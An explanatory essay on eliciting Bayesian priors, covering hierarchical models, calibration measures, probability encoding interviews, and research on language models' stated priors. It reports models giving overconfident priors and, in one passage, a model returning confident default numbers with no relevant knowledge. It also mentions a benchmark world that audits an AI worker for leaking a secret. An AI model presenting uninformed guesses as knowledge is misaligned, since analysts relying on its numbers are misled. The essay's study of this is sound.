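# Can methods for eliciting expert priors show whether a language model's stated priors are calibrated?

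## Priors, hierarchical models, and asking for numbers

In Bayesian statistics, an analyst describes an unknown quantity by a probability distribution and revises that distribution as data come in. The distribution before the data are considered is called the prior. Sometimes the analyst has to ask an expert for the knowledge that should go into it. Statisticians call this prior elicitation and have studied it since the 1960s. In the past few years, they have begun to put the same questions to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and Gemini, which learn from huge collections of text to answer questions in words or numbers. How much a poor answer matters depends on how strongly the prior influences the analyst's conclusions.

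### Bayes' rule and the weight of a prior

Bayes' rule is the recipe for combining a prior with data. With θ for the unknown quantity and y for the data, it reads:

p(θ | y) = p(y | θ) × p(θ) / p(y)

Here p(θ) is the prior. The likelihood, p(y | θ), is the probability of seeing these data if the unknown quantity had the value θ. The denominator only rescales the result so that the probabilities add up to one. The posterior, p(θ | y), is the analyst's distribution after seeing the data. Each candidate value's probability rises or falls from its prior according to how probable the data would be if that value were the true one.

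The UK Health Security Agency's annual report, *Surveillance of surgical site infections in NHS hospitals in England*, puts the risk of infection after surgery at 8.3% for large bowel surgery, 0.5% for hip replacement and 0.4% for knee replacement. Suppose an analyst wants to estimate the true infection rate for bowel surgery at one hospital, and his prior is centred on 8% with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The hospital then records 8 infections in 50 operations, a raw rate of 16%.

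The prior has the same effect as data from a batch of earlier operations. The outcome of a single operation at 8% risk has a variance of 0.08 × 0.92 = 0.0736, and the prior has a variance of 0.02² = 0.0004. The first is 184 times the second, so the prior counts for about 184 operations. It therefore outweighs the 50 real ones, and the posterior mean is 9.7%. If the hospital had recorded 160 infections in 1,000 operations, the same raw rate, the posterior mean would be 14.8%.

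A second analyst starts from 5% instead of 8%, with the same standard deviation. After 50 operations his estimate is 8.3%, well below the first analyst's, but after 1,000 he also reaches about 14.8%. As data accumulate, the prior goes from largely determining the estimate to hardly affecting it.

### The hospital example

In the financial year 2024 to 2025, 17 hospitals sent the agency data on large bowel surgery. An analyst could treat each one separately, which leaves the small ones at the mercy of chance, or lump them all together, which ignores real differences between them. A hierarchical model is the compromise. Each hospital j has its own true rate θ_j, and the rates come from a common distribution:

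θ_j ~ N(μ, τ²)

This is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation τ. The mean μ is the average rate across hospitals of this kind. The between-group standard deviation τ measures how much hospitals truly differ, once the luck of the draw is out of the picture. Both are unknown, so both need priors. (Analysts often move rates to a logarithmic scale first, since a normal distribution can stray below zero. Percentage points are easier to read and do little harm here as long as τ is well below μ.)

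Röver, Bender and colleagues (2020), in *On weakly informative prior distributions for the heterogeneity parameter*, give two ways to interpret τ. About 95% of the groups lie within 1.96τ of μ, and the median gap between two randomly chosen groups is 0.95τ. The table applies these to the hospitals, with μ held at 8%, and also shows how each value of τ affects the two sets of results above.

| τ, in percentage points | 95% of hospitals lie between | Median gap between two hospitals | Estimate after 8 infections in 50 | Estimate after 160 infections in 1,000 |
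|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.0% and 9.0% | 0.5 points | 8.1% | 10.0% |
| 2 | 4.1% and 11.9% | 1.9 points | 9.7% | 14.8% |
| 4 | 0.2% and 15.8% | 3.8 points | 12.2% | 15.6% |

The pull towards the average is called shrinkage, and τ sets its strength. If hospitals barely differ, a raw rate of 16% is probably bad luck, and the model moves the estimate most of the way to the average. If they differ a lot, the estimate stays closer to 16%.

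Manda, Gale and colleagues (2012), in *Statistical profiling of hospital performance using acute coronary syndrome mortality*, compared 30-day death rates after heart attacks and related conditions in 128 hospitals in England and Wales. They found 33 unusually good or bad hospitals when they estimated each one separately, but only 11 when they used a hierarchical model with the same definition of unusual. They call the prior for the between-hospital variation "critical" because it determines the amount of shrinkage.

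The parameter τ is also harder to learn than μ. There may be thousands of patients, but estimating τ depends mainly on the number of hospitals, and 17 hospitals supply only 17 rates from which to judge the spread. Those rates are also noisy. If every hospital performed 50 operations and had the same true risk of 8%, chance alone would give the recorded rates a standard deviation of 3.8 points, nearly twice a τ of 2. Gelman (2006), in *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models*, points out that the data in such a model can never rule out a τ of zero. For μ, by contrast, there is typically enough data that any reasonable vague prior will do.

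Gelman's example uses coaching programmes for the SAT, an American school test with scores from 200 to 800. With results from eight schools and a flat prior on τ, the posterior mostly stayed below 20 points. When he kept only the first three schools, the posterior grew an extremely long tail that included values well above his realistic ceiling of about 100 points. A prior that gently discouraged values above 50 removed much of that tail, so with three schools the upper end of the posterior depended largely on the prior. A popular and supposedly neutral default, the inverse-gamma distribution, pushed τ towards zero even with all eight schools. Manda and colleagues used that default for their hospitals, noted its known bias and tried a flat prior as a check. The bias probably had little effect with 128 hospitals, but an analyst with only 17 groups, or 5, has less protection against it.

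A quantile is the value below which an unknown quantity lies with a stated probability. If an expert puts her 5% quantile for μ, the hospitals' average infection rate, at 6% and her 95% quantile at 11%, she thinks there is a one in twenty chance that μ is below 6% and a one in twenty chance that it is above 11%. The range from 6% to 11% is a 90% credible interval, meaning that under her distribution μ lies inside it with probability 0.9. Credible intervals can come from a prior or a posterior.

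The prior predictive distribution is the distribution of data that the model and its priors imply before any data are collected. To simulate it, the analyst draws a μ and a τ from their priors, draws a hospital's rate θ_j from N(μ, τ²), draws a number of infections at that rate, and repeats these steps thousands of times. For example, τ might have a half-normal prior (the positive half of a bell curve) with a scale of 2 points. By Röver and colleagues' figures, τ then has a median of 1.35 points and a 95% quantile of 3.92, and a new hospital's true rate falls within 4.37 points of μ with 95% probability. If μ is 8%, that range is 3.6% to 12.4%. Adding the chance variation in 100 operations gives a range of roughly 2 to 15 infections, which a surgeon can object to without knowing what τ is.

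### Who supplies the prior

An analyst can draw on several sources for a prior. *Prior knowledge elicitation* (Mikkola, Martin and colleagues, 2021), a review of the field, lists published literature and databases, data from earlier studies, and various defaults, some chosen to influence the result as little as possible and others to keep it stable. The last source is an expert, whom the analyst questions by a fixed procedure before turning the expert's answers into a distribution. In the hospital example, the surveillance report is nearly enough to set the prior for μ. The analyst is more likely to need an expert's help with τ, especially for a new operation or in a country that keeps no such records.

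And yet few analysts formally interview anyone. Mikkola and colleagues give three kinds of reason, to which they assign about equal weight:

- **Technical.** Nobody knows how to elicit priors accurately and efficiently for an arbitrary model. The well-understood methods handle one parameter at a time or one particular family of models, while most real models have many parameters whose joint behaviour matters.
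- **Practical.** The tools stand apart from the software in which people build models. Someone writing a model in Stan, a widely used program for Bayesian analysis, cannot simply open an elicitation window for it. Testing whether elicitation helps is expensive as well, since it means recruiting highly trained people for a modelling job that may take weeks or months.
- **Societal.** The field has no famous success to point to, so users do not ask for better tools and funders do not pay for them. Many scientists also distrust subjective priors to begin with.

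The reasons reinforce one another, because a famous success would require good tools, and developing those takes money that such a success would attract. This is the reviewers' own assessment, based partly on their dealings with users of Bayesian software, and they say they lack direct evidence for some of it. It does fit how statisticians learn the subject. When Vehtari, one of the reviewers, announced the paper on a statistics blog, a co-author of the textbook *Bayesian Data Analysis* replied that he was embarrassed by how little any of its editions covered elicitation.

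### Asking a language model

A language model seems to remove the practical obstacle, because it is always available, answers in seconds for very little money, and was trained on text about nearly every subject. *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (Zou and Liu, 2026) describes the usual method for regression, where the unknowns are the effects of several variables on an outcome. The user describes the problem and the variables to the model and asks for a mean and a standard deviation for each effect. Zou and Liu used one fixed prompt in their own tests on house prices, diabetes and breast cancer. The method has spread to automated modelling pipelines and to studies of patient survival, including an analysis of an aggressive brain cancer in *Large Language Model-Derived Priors Can Improve Bayesian Survival Analyses* (2025).

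The benefit so far is inconsistent. Across 18 outside problems, Zou and Liu found that centring the prior on the model's means improved predictions on six and worsened them on four. They also judged the model's stated standard deviations unreliable. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) reports that on an earlier benchmark, OpenEstimate, priors from six leading models were often inaccurate and overconfident.

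The nearest real case to the hospital example comes from Arai, Selby and colleagues (2025), in *How many patients could we save with LLM priors?*. They modelled adverse events, meaning medical problems that arise during a trial, in 468 prostate cancer patients at 125 sites. Sites averaged 3.74 patients, so shrinkage matters a great deal. Each site has its own event rate, and the rates follow a gamma distribution with parameters α and β, which have the same role as μ and τ. They asked two language models, Llama 3.3 and the medically trained MedGemma, for priors on α and β. They told the models in the prompt to draw on expert knowledge and avoid vague or default values.

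The paper's main claim is that using the model's prior could reduce the number of patients needed by about 66. With 80% of the training data, the best Llama prior scored −4.093 on a measure of how much probability the fitted model assigns to patients outside that data (higher is better). A standard prior from earlier research scored −4.103 with all the data. The difference of 0.01 is small compared with the standard deviations of the two scores, which both exceed 0.1. Of the 12 combinations of model, prompt and settings, five did better than the standard prior, one tied and six did worse, contrary to the paper's statement that every model-supplied prior did better.

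The models' answers are more revealing than their scores, because a good prediction after the data are in is weak evidence that the prior was any good. In the sample replies that Arai and colleagues print for the prompt that does not name the disease, Llama's numbers imply a median of 0.2 for the average number of adverse events per patient across sites, while MedGemma's imply a median of 10. The two models differed fiftyfold on a basic fact about clinical trials, so at least one of them was badly off. But data from about 100 sites largely corrected the difference, and the two models' best results with this prompt were almost identical, at −3.842 and −3.844.

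In other fields, no data will arrive to correct the prior. AI risk modelling tries to put probabilities on the steps by which an AI system could contribute to serious harm, such as a major cyberattack. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts considered where those probabilities should come from. People who know both the domain and AI are scarce, and structured interviews with them are slow and costly, so the participants discussed having language models act as experts. Some doubted the idea because it is new and lacks empirical support, but there was a strong desire to test it.

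Calibration against ground truth means checking whether stated probabilities match how often events happen. The report calls this "a key unresolved challenge". The catastrophes in question have not occurred, so nobody can score the forecasts against outcomes. Groups of human experts disagree with one another, which makes them an unreliable standard for comparison. Using a language model may also be circular, because it would be helping to assess the dangers of systems built like itself.

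A model will state a prior when a prompt demands numbers, even if it has no relevant knowledge, which makes its priors harder to assess. Zou and Liu removed the variable names from their prompts, so the model had no relevant knowledge to draw on. Claude Opus 4.7 still returned a complete prior every time, with mean zero and standard deviation one for each effect, which is a textbook default. When they forbade zero as an answer, the model returned a fixed pattern of numbers that depended on each variable's position in the list.

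Mikkola and colleagues repeat a warning from the elicitation literature that most people cannot express what they know as probabilities, but will still give probabilities if asked, sometimes after very superficial thought. Statisticians designed their interview methods with this weakness in mind. A language model, too, will always return numbers, and the question is what evidence would justify trusting them.

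## What it means for a stated prior to be calibrated

Suppose a surgeon gives a separate prior for the infection rate at each of 100 hospitals, and the true rates later come to light. Her priors are calibrated if about 5 of the true rates fall below her 5% quantiles, about 25 below her 25% quantiles, about 50 below her medians, and so on for every other probability. In symbols, let x_i be the truth for question i and F_i⁻¹(p) the stated p-quantile. Then, as the number of questions n grows, for every p between 0 and 1:

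(1/n) × Σ 1[x_i ≤ F_i⁻¹(p)] → p

The bracketed term equals 1 when the truth falls at or below the quantile and 0 otherwise. This is essentially what Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, call probabilistic calibration. They stress that it is a joint property of the forecasts and the outcomes, so the forecasts alone are not enough to assess it.

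A single question also cannot show whether a respondent is calibrated, because coverage on one question can only be 0% or 100%. If the surgeon's 90% interval for one hospital runs from 6% to 11% and the true rate is 12%, her interval has missed, but a calibrated respondent's 90% intervals miss one time in ten. A truth ten standard deviations from the centre of a prior would be a good reason to distrust it, but one prior is neither calibrated nor miscalibrated. The fiftyfold disagreement between Llama and MedGemma about adverse events also does not show how often either model's intervals contain the truth.

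### Four properties that are not calibration

Suppose the hospitals' true rates are normally distributed with a mean of 8% and a standard deviation of 2 points. For each hospital, the surgeon states a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The errors in her central estimates are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 point, whether the estimate is high or low.

Her report is faithful, because she would bet her own money on these distributions. It is coherent, because all her probabilities for a hospital come from one distribution and so obey the rules of probability. It is reasonably accurate, because about two thirds of her estimates are within one percentage point of the true rate, although the rates mostly range from 4% to 12%. It is sharp, because her 90% intervals are only 1.6 percentage points wide. But those intervals contain the true rate only 59%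 of the time, so she is badly overconfident.

A hospital registrar who knows nothing about individual hospitals states the same prior for all of them, with mean 8% and standard deviation 2 points. He is perfectly calibrated, but his answers are useless to anyone who wants to know which hospitals have a problem. Gneiting and colleagues call such a respondent climatological, after the forecaster who quotes the long-run weather record every day. According to *Probabilistic Recalibration of Forecasts* (2019), two calibrated forecasters who differ in sharpness differ only in the information they use.

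Older texts do not always keep these terms apart. Stael von Holstein and Matheson (1978), in *A Manual for Encoding Probability Distributions*, distinguish accuracy, honesty and calibration, but they use "calibrated" both for probabilities that agree with the subject's own judgment and for probabilities that match frequencies. A subject can be calibrated in the first sense, which is closer to faithful report, and still be wrong about the world.

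People most easily confuse calibration with coherence, perhaps because a theorem links the two. *Constructive Probability, Foundations and Numerical Analysis for mathematical finance and machine learning* (2026) notes that a coherent assessor is calibrated under exchangeability, which roughly means that the order of the cases carries no information, but it treats coherence and calibration as different claims. The link comes from learning, because someone who updates coherently over a long run of similar cases will normally end up quoting the observed frequency. A prior stated once, before any data, has not been corrected in this way.

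*Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (Kato, 2026) shows that calibration does not guarantee coherence either. Suppose an event happens half the time, and a respondent who always knows whether it will happen gives it a probability of 1 or 0 accordingly. Asked separately for the probability that it will not happen, he always answers one half. Each set of answers matches the frequencies perfectly, but his two probabilities add up to 1.5 or 0.5, when coherence requires them to add up to 1.

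### The measures

Coverage is the simplest measure. With l_i and u_i for the ends of the stated interval:

coverage = (1/n) × Σ 1[l_i ≤ x_i ≤ u_i]

Coverage, the fraction of stated intervals that contain the truth, should be close to 0.9 for calibrated 90% intervals. Coverage doesn't measure where the misses fall, so a respondent whose misses are all on the low side can still reach 90%. The analyst can detect this with quartile frequencies. The three stated quartiles divide the range of possible values into four parts, and each part should contain a quarter of the truths. With a full distribution, the analyst can make a finer check by computing F_i(x_i), the stated probability of a value at or below the truth, for every question. If the respondent is calibrated, these numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1.

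Other measures give every answer a penalty and average the penalties. The interval score, or Winkler score, adds the width of the interval to a charge for missing. For an interval with stated probability 1 − α:

interval score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance from the truth to the interval)

The distance is zero if the interval contains the truth. For 90% intervals, α is 0.1, so each point of distance costs 20. The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, judges the whole distribution:

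CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1[z ≥ x])² dz

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) measures the gap between the stated cumulative distribution and a step function that jumps from 0 to 1 at the true value. If the respondent gives a single number, the CRPS equals the absolute error. Lower is better for both scores.

The table shows long-run results for the two respondents above, and for the surgeon after she doubles her standard deviations to 1 point without changing her estimates.

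| Respondent | Coverage of 90% intervals | Truths in each quarter | Interval width | Interval score | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon | 59% | 37%, 13%, 13%, 37% | 1.6 points | 6.3 | 0.61 |
| Registrar | 90% | 25% each | 6.6 points | 8.3 | 1.13 |
| Surgeon, doubled | 90% | 25% each | 3.3 points | 4.1 | 0.56 |

The overconfident surgeon beats the perfectly calibrated registrar on both scores, and by a wide margin on the CRPS. Both scores are proper, meaning that a respondent gets the best expected score by stating what she believes. That is a good reason to use them to rank or pay respondents. But a proper score combines calibration with how much the respondent knows, so a large advantage in knowledge can hide serious miscalibration.

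*Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score* (Arnold, Walz and colleagues, 2023) splits the average CRPS into miscalibration, discrimination (how well the forecasts tell cases apart) and the uncertainty of the outcomes. The score equals miscalibration minus discrimination plus uncertainty. For the surgeon, that is 0.046 − 0.564 + 1.128 = 0.610. Her intervals miss about a third of the true values they should contain, but this overconfidence adds less than 0.05 to her score.

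The same confusion appears in research on language models. Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *OpenEstimate*, asked models for priors on 178 statistics about wages, company finance and health. They define calibration correctly, by how often the truth falls into each stated quantile range, but then measure it by CRPS, relative to the score of an estimate from five sampled cases. The worst ratio in their calibration results is 19.17, for a small Llama model on the health questions. They excluded a model of that size from other comparisons because it misread the units. A weight stated in the wrong units gets a very poor CRPS however sensible the stated uncertainty is, so such a ratio is weak evidence about calibration.

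### How many questions it takes

Coverage measured on a few questions is a noisy estimate. Twenty 90% intervals from a calibrated respondent capture 18 truths on average. If the questions are independent, the number captured follows a binomial distribution, and the chance of 15 or fewer is:

P(X ≤ 15) = Σ C(20, k) × 0.9^k × 0.1^(20−k), summed over k = 0 to 15, ≈ 0.043

An analyst who treats 15 or fewer intervals containing the true value, out of twenty, as proof of overconfidence will wrongly classify a calibrated respondent as overconfident about 4% of the time. The rule would identify the surgeon, whose true coverage is 59%, as overconfident about 96% of the time. It would miss a respondent with a true coverage of 75% about 41% of the time, so twenty questions can reliably reveal only severe overconfidence.

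The standard error of measured coverage is √(c(1 − c)/n), where c is the true coverage and n is the number of questions. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* asked for 95% intervals on 400 questions, 100 from each of four datasets. A calibrated model would have a standard error of 1.1 points, so its measured coverage would nearly always fall between 92% and 98%. Every model in the study had coverage below 50%, which is too low for sampling error to explain.

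The true standard error is often larger than the one the formula gives. At its lowest effort setting, DeepSeek-Reasoner failed to give a usable answer to 88.8% of the questions, which leaves about 45 answers and a standard error of 3.2 points. Answers to questions from the same dataset also tend to share errors, because a model that underestimates one disease may underestimate the next. If hits and misses within each dataset had a correlation of just 0.1, the standard error with all 400 questions would rise from 1.1 to 3.6 points.

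Some summary measures also have another problem. They group the answers, take the absolute gap between stated probability and frequency in each group, and report the sum of the gaps or the largest one. Because the gaps are absolute, chance gaps in opposite directions cannot cancel out. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) applied the largest-gap version to probabilities known to be exactly right, and the estimated error was still above zero at every sample size tried.

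### Which questions

Suppose a respondent gives 90% intervals for 100 questions about surgical infections and 100 about wages. The intervals contain the true value for 82 of the infection questions and 98 of the wage questions. Overall coverage is 90%, even though he is overconfident about infections and underconfident about wages. An analyst who wants a prior for infection rates should not rely on the overall figure.

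Gneiting and colleagues discuss a more extreme case, credited to the meteorologist Thomas Hamill. A master forecaster assigns each task at random to one of three students. One student's forecasts are always half a unit too high, another's are always half a unit too low, and the third's are centred correctly but have a variance of 1.69 instead of the correct 1. Although every forecast is wrong, the results look almost perfectly calibrated over 10,000 simulated cases because the errors cancel. In the long run, the share of true values below any stated quantile differs from that quantile's stated probability by at most 0.0032.

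Language models' accuracy varies by topic. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, they came closer to the truth than a flat guess of 50% on 89% of questions about personality traits, but on only 61% of questions from a US health survey. These figures measure accuracy, but they give little reason to assume that calibration carries over from one subject to another. An analyst can check calibration within each group of questions, a requirement that computer scientists call multicalibration, but the samples are smaller. If 400 questions are divided into ten groups of 40, each group's coverage at the 95% level has a standard error of about 3.4 points. The analyst also has to choose groups that matter for the problem at hand.

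Dai and colleagues avoid much of this difficulty by building worlds in which the correct probability for every case is known. ProbabilityBench contains three: journal peer review, company defaults, and audits of an AI worker that may be leaking a secret. In each world, hidden factors determine the outcome by a fixed rule, and a short memo reveals some of them. The correct probability is the total probability of the combinations of factors that fit the memo and lead to the outcome, divided by the total probability of all combinations that fit the memo. For one memo about a healthcare company, the correct probability of default is 12.3%.

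The leak world shows that an auditor can be calibrated and still give the wrong probabilities. The worker hides a secret letter in a file name half the time, at a position that depends on the type of report. An auditor who answers 50% for every memo is calibrated. But when the memo narrows the secret to four letters, the correct probability of a leak is 26/30, or 87%, if the letter at that position is one of the four, and zero if it is not, so 50% is wrong either way.

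Because they know the correct probability p*, Dai and colleagues can compare it with the stated probability q case by case. They use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over cases:

KL = p* × log(p*/q) + (1 − p*) × log((1 − p*)/(1 − q))

The average divergence is zero only when every answer is exactly right. The auditor who always says 50% gets about 0.47 in the four-letter case. Among 16 models that saw 25 example memos with their outcomes, GPT-5.6 Terra did best on peer review and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did best on the other two worlds. More examples did not always help. On peer review, the average divergence of GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model, rose from 0.199 with no examples to 0.411 with 50.

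In this setting, a single probability can be right or wrong. However, the questions concern yes-or-no events, and the rules are invented. The simulated journal accepts a paper when its weighted score reaches 11.5 and it has no serious flaw, so a model that knows real journals very well might still give the wrong probability. ProbabilityBench is a better test of how models infer probabilities from a description and examples than of the priors they bring from training.

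### Parameters that nobody observes

So far, there has always been a true value to compare the prior with. An infection rate is nearly observable if a hospital performs enough operations. But nobody ever observes the between-group standard deviation τ or a regression coefficient. Both are parameters of a model, and their values depend on how the analyst sets it up. For example, τ changes with which hospitals the analyst includes and whether the model uses percentage points or logarithms.

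An estimate from a larger dataset can stand in for the true value. For their real datasets, Zou and Liu treated the coefficients of an ordinary regression on all the data as the truth. Because these coefficients are uncertain, Zou and Liu put the total distance between them and the model's prior means at 0.76, give or take 0.26, for a dataset of 442 diabetes patients. Renda and colleagues likewise record a standard error for each of their statistics.

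This uncertainty makes a calibrated respondent look overconfident. Suppose the true τ is 2 points and the analyst estimates it from 17 hospitals. Even if he knew each hospital's rate exactly, his estimate would have a standard error of about 0.35 points. If a calibrated respondent's priors for such parameters have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, only about 82% of her 90% intervals would contain the estimate. The analyst can correct for this by widening her distribution to include the estimate's error before scoring it, but he has to know that error.

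The respondent and the analyst may also mean different things by the same parameter. For example, larger houses tend to have more rooms, so the effect of an extra room on price depends on whether size is held fixed. A regression coefficient is the effect with the other variables held fixed, but Zou and Liu found that the models tended to give the effect of each variable taken alone. On their California housing data, they attribute 97% of the squared error in the prior means to this mismatch. An interval that misses the coefficient for this reason may still be a good estimate of the variable's effect taken alone.

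In a simulation, the true parameter is known because the analyst chooses it. But when Zou and Liu drew coefficients at random, nothing the model had learned could help predict them. They also wrote problems whose coefficients follow from formulas, such as the drop in pressure along a pipe, and on these the model got the signs right but not the sizes. Other parameters, such as the variation between hospitals, don't follow from a formula.

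The remaining option is to test what the prior implies for data. The choice of question matters because different priors can imply the same answer to some questions. Suppose one expert is unsure of the average rate μ, with a standard deviation of 2 points, and thinks that τ is 0.5. Another is fairly sure of μ, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and thinks that τ is 2. For the true rate at one new hospital, both priors imply a standard deviation of √(2² + 0.5²), or 2.1 points, so checking them against one hospital at a time could not distinguish them. Yet the two priors would shrink a hospital's results by very different amounts. They do differ on the gap between two hospitals, with a median gap of 0.5 points for the first expert and 1.9 for the second. Even then, 17 hospitals with the same τ provide only one test of a prior for τ. To call such priors calibrated, an analyst needs many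 separate sets of groups, such as different operations or different countries, each with its own τ.

### Whether a prior has to answer to outcomes

Some Bayesians would reject judging priors by their calibration. On the personalist view, as *Quantum-Bayesian Coherence* (2013) describes it, your probability for an event is the price at which you would buy or sell a ticket that pays one dollar if the event happens. That probability is "solely a statement about the agent who assigns it", and nothing about the event can make it right or wrong. The view requires only coherence, which means you should not accept a set of bets that you can see will lose money whatever happens. A sincere and coherent surgeon therefore meets every standard this view sets, even if her 90% intervals contain the true value 59% of the time.

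This view of probability is consistent, but it gives other people no reason to adopt the surgeon's prior. If a hospital regulator uses that prior to make decisions, the surgeon's overconfidence can harm patients even if she is sincere. Indifference to outcomes is hard to defend even for the surgeon herself. *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* (2014) cites the statistician Philip Dawid's 1982 point that an agent who updates beliefs should want to be calibrated.

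The regulator can also be a subjectivist and care about calibration, because the surgeon's record is evidence the regulator can use in forming his own beliefs. Stael von Holstein and Matheson give an example in which events that a subject rates at 20% have happened 35% of the time. A decision maker who knows this might use 35% the next time the subject says 20%, to the extent that he finds the record relevant. The record gives him a reason to hold a different belief, without implying that the subject's belief was wrong by the subject's own standards. An analyst who takes a prior from a language model is in the regulator's position. The personalist defence is weaker for a model, since it is not clear that a model has bets of its own that its stated probabilities could describe.

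## How probability encoding works and what it assumes

In the 1970s, decision analysts at the Stanford Research Institute developed probability encoding, an interview for turning one person's knowledge of an uncertain quantity into a probability distribution. *Probability Encoding in Decision Analysis* (Spetzler and Staël von Holstein, 1975) described the method, and three years later a manual by Staël von Holstein and Matheson set it out at length, with sample questions and a worked session. A trained interviewer questions the expert, called the subject, usually for 30 to 90 minutes. In about half of cases, the preparation takes longer than the questions about probability.

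The preparation is meant to reduce bias, which they define as a "discrepancy between a subject's response and an accurate description of his underlying knowledge". This definition compares the response with what the subject knows, not with what is true. A surgeon who expects an infection rate of 8% and says so is unbiased in this sense even if the rate turns out to be 12%. If she expects 8% but says 6% to protect her hospital's reputation, she is biased even if the rate turns out to be 6%.

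A bias can move the whole distribution up or down, or change its width. The usual change in width is what they call central bias, which makes the distribution narrower than the subject's knowledge justifies. They compare these errors to misjudging distance in haze. People unconsciously treat haze as a sign of distance, so a mountain looks too far away on a hazy day, even to someone who knows about the effect. But a pilot who knows about it can correct for it, and an interviewer who knows the usual errors can help a subject do the same.

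### Before the numbers

The interview has five stages: motivating, structuring, conditioning, encoding and verifying. In the first, the interviewer explains the purpose and looks for reasons the subject might skew his answers. A sales manager may forecast low so that he can beat the forecast, and an expert may give a narrow range because he thinks experts ought to know. The interviewer points out that giving a distribution, unlike giving a single forecast, doesn't commit the subject to one number. In the worked session, a disguised version of a real interview, a marketing man forecasts yearly sales of a new machine called THETA. He boasts that as a salesman he always beat his own estimate by 400%, so the interviewer knows to expect low figures.

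In the structuring stage, the analyst defines the question precisely. A question passes the clairvoyance test if someone who could see the future could answer it with a single number, without asking for clarification. "The price of wheat in 1980" fails because the clairvoyant would need to know the kind of wheat, the quantity, the date and the exchange. "The infection rate after bowel surgery" also fails until the analyst names the hospital, the year and the number of days after surgery within which an infection counts. The between-group standard deviation τ is harder to make precise, since the clairvoyant would have to ask which statistical model the analyst had in mind.

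This stage also brings out hidden assumptions. The marketing man first gave 2,000 machines as a really high figure for THETA. Further questions showed that he was counting only sales for accounting, and when the interviewer asked him to include other uses, he raised the figure to 3,000.

In the conditioning stage, the interviewer tries to reduce the subject's likely errors before asking for any probabilities. One common error is to rely too much on the details of the case and too little on experience with similar cases. In one of the manual's examples, an engineer guesses that a new machine will run for 250 hours between failures. Similar machines average about 150 hours and range from 90 to 300. The interviewer explains that when a quantity is hard to predict, the true value tends to lie between the first guess and the class average, and the engineer lowers his estimate to 200.

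Another error is anchoring, where an estimate stays too close to a number that the subject has heard or thought of. In an appendix to the manual, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky describe asking one group for the probability that Turkey had more than 5 million people, and another group for the probability that it had more than 65 million. Both groups then estimated the population. The first group's median estimate was 25 million and the second's was 35 million, although the psychologists had told both groups that the number in the question was arbitrary. An interviewer should therefore avoid mentioning numbers or opening with a request for a best guess.

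People also judge an event more likely when examples come easily to mind, an error known as availability. To counter both anchoring and availability, the manual has the interviewer ask the subject to explain an extreme outcome as if it had already happened. The interviewer might say to the surgeon, "Suppose you learn next year that the infection rate was 20%. What happened?" People can fairly easily explain an outcome once they imagine it as a fact, and the explanation brings up possibilities they had left out. When one subject in the manual has to explain why a hostile air force has 200 aircraft in a province, he realises he had not considered that an ally might have supplied more of them.

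### Asking for probabilities

The main tool of the encoding stage is the probability wheel, a disc with a blue sector, an orange sector and a fixed pointer. The interviewer asks whether the surgeon would rather bet on an infection rate below 8% or on the wheel stopping with the pointer in the orange. He resizes the orange sector until she has no preference. If orange then covers 40% of the wheel, her probability of a rate below 8% is 0.4.

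The wheel works best for probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9, because people have trouble telling very small sectors apart. For rarer events, Stael von Holstein and Matheson suggest comparisons such as ten heads in a row (about 1 in 1,000) or a royal flush in poker, which they put at roughly 1 in 65,000. That figure is the chance of being dealt any straight flush in five cards. A royal flush is ten times rarer, and the error shows that even specialists can misjudge small probabilities. Stael von Holstein and Matheson generally prefer to break a rare event into a sequence of more likely steps and ask about each one.

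The table shows the main kinds of question, applied to the infection rate at one hospital.

| Kind of question | Example | What the subject supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed value, with the wheel | Would you rather bet on a rate below 8% or on orange? | A probability, through choices |
| Fixed value, direct | What is the probability that the rate is below 8%? | A probability |
| Fixed probability, direct | What rate has a 10% chance of being too high? | A quantile |
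| Interval technique | Is the rate more likely to be above or below 8%? What about 7%? | The median, then the quartiles |
| Named distribution | What are the mean and standard deviation of your normal distribution? | Parameters |

The manual recommends starting with the wheel and fixed values. The interviewer begins with two easy choices, then asks about five to ten values in no particular order. He plots the answers out of the subject's sight, so that she doesn't adjust later answers to fit a smooth curve.

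He turns to the interval technique only after that. He divides the range of possible values in two and moves the dividing point until the subject finds both parts equally likely, which gives the median. Dividing each half in the same way gives the quartiles. The technique's weakness is that people tend to adjust too little from the median when they set the quartiles.

In the THETA session, for example, the marketing man used the interval technique to put his quartiles at 1,000 and 1,400 machines, which means a 50% chance of sales between those figures, and he stood by this in a consistency check. But when he later used the wheel, he gave a 35% chance of sales below 1,000, and the final curve had 65% of the probability below 1,400, which leaves only about 30% in between. The interviewer trusted the wheel because, in his experience, the interval technique gives distributions that are too narrow.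 Nobody could tell from the marketing man's answers alone which width was his real belief.

Abbas and colleagues compared fixed values with fixed probabilities in *A Comparison of Two Probability Encoding Methods* (2008). Participants compared events with a wheel. In one condition, the wheel's probability stayed fixed and the value of the quantity varied. In the other, the value stayed fixed and the participants arrived at a probability. Fixed values did slightly but consistently better on accuracy, precision and keeping the answers in the right order. They were also slightly faster, and most participants preferred them. A plausible reason, taken from the manual, is that a fixed-value question is about a single event, while a fixed-probability question makes the subject judge a series of events until one fits.

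More recent evidence favours fixed probabilities for identifying good forecasters. Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, had 1,147 people forecast quantities such as exchange rates in repeated online surveys. Participants either stated five quantiles or divided 100% among ranges of values that the researchers had chosen. The correlation between a person's accuracy in the first survey and in the fifth was 0.58 with quantiles and 0.26 with probabilities. This does not show that quantiles gave more accurate distributions. Some participants also misunderstood the quantile questions and gave lower values for higher quantiles.

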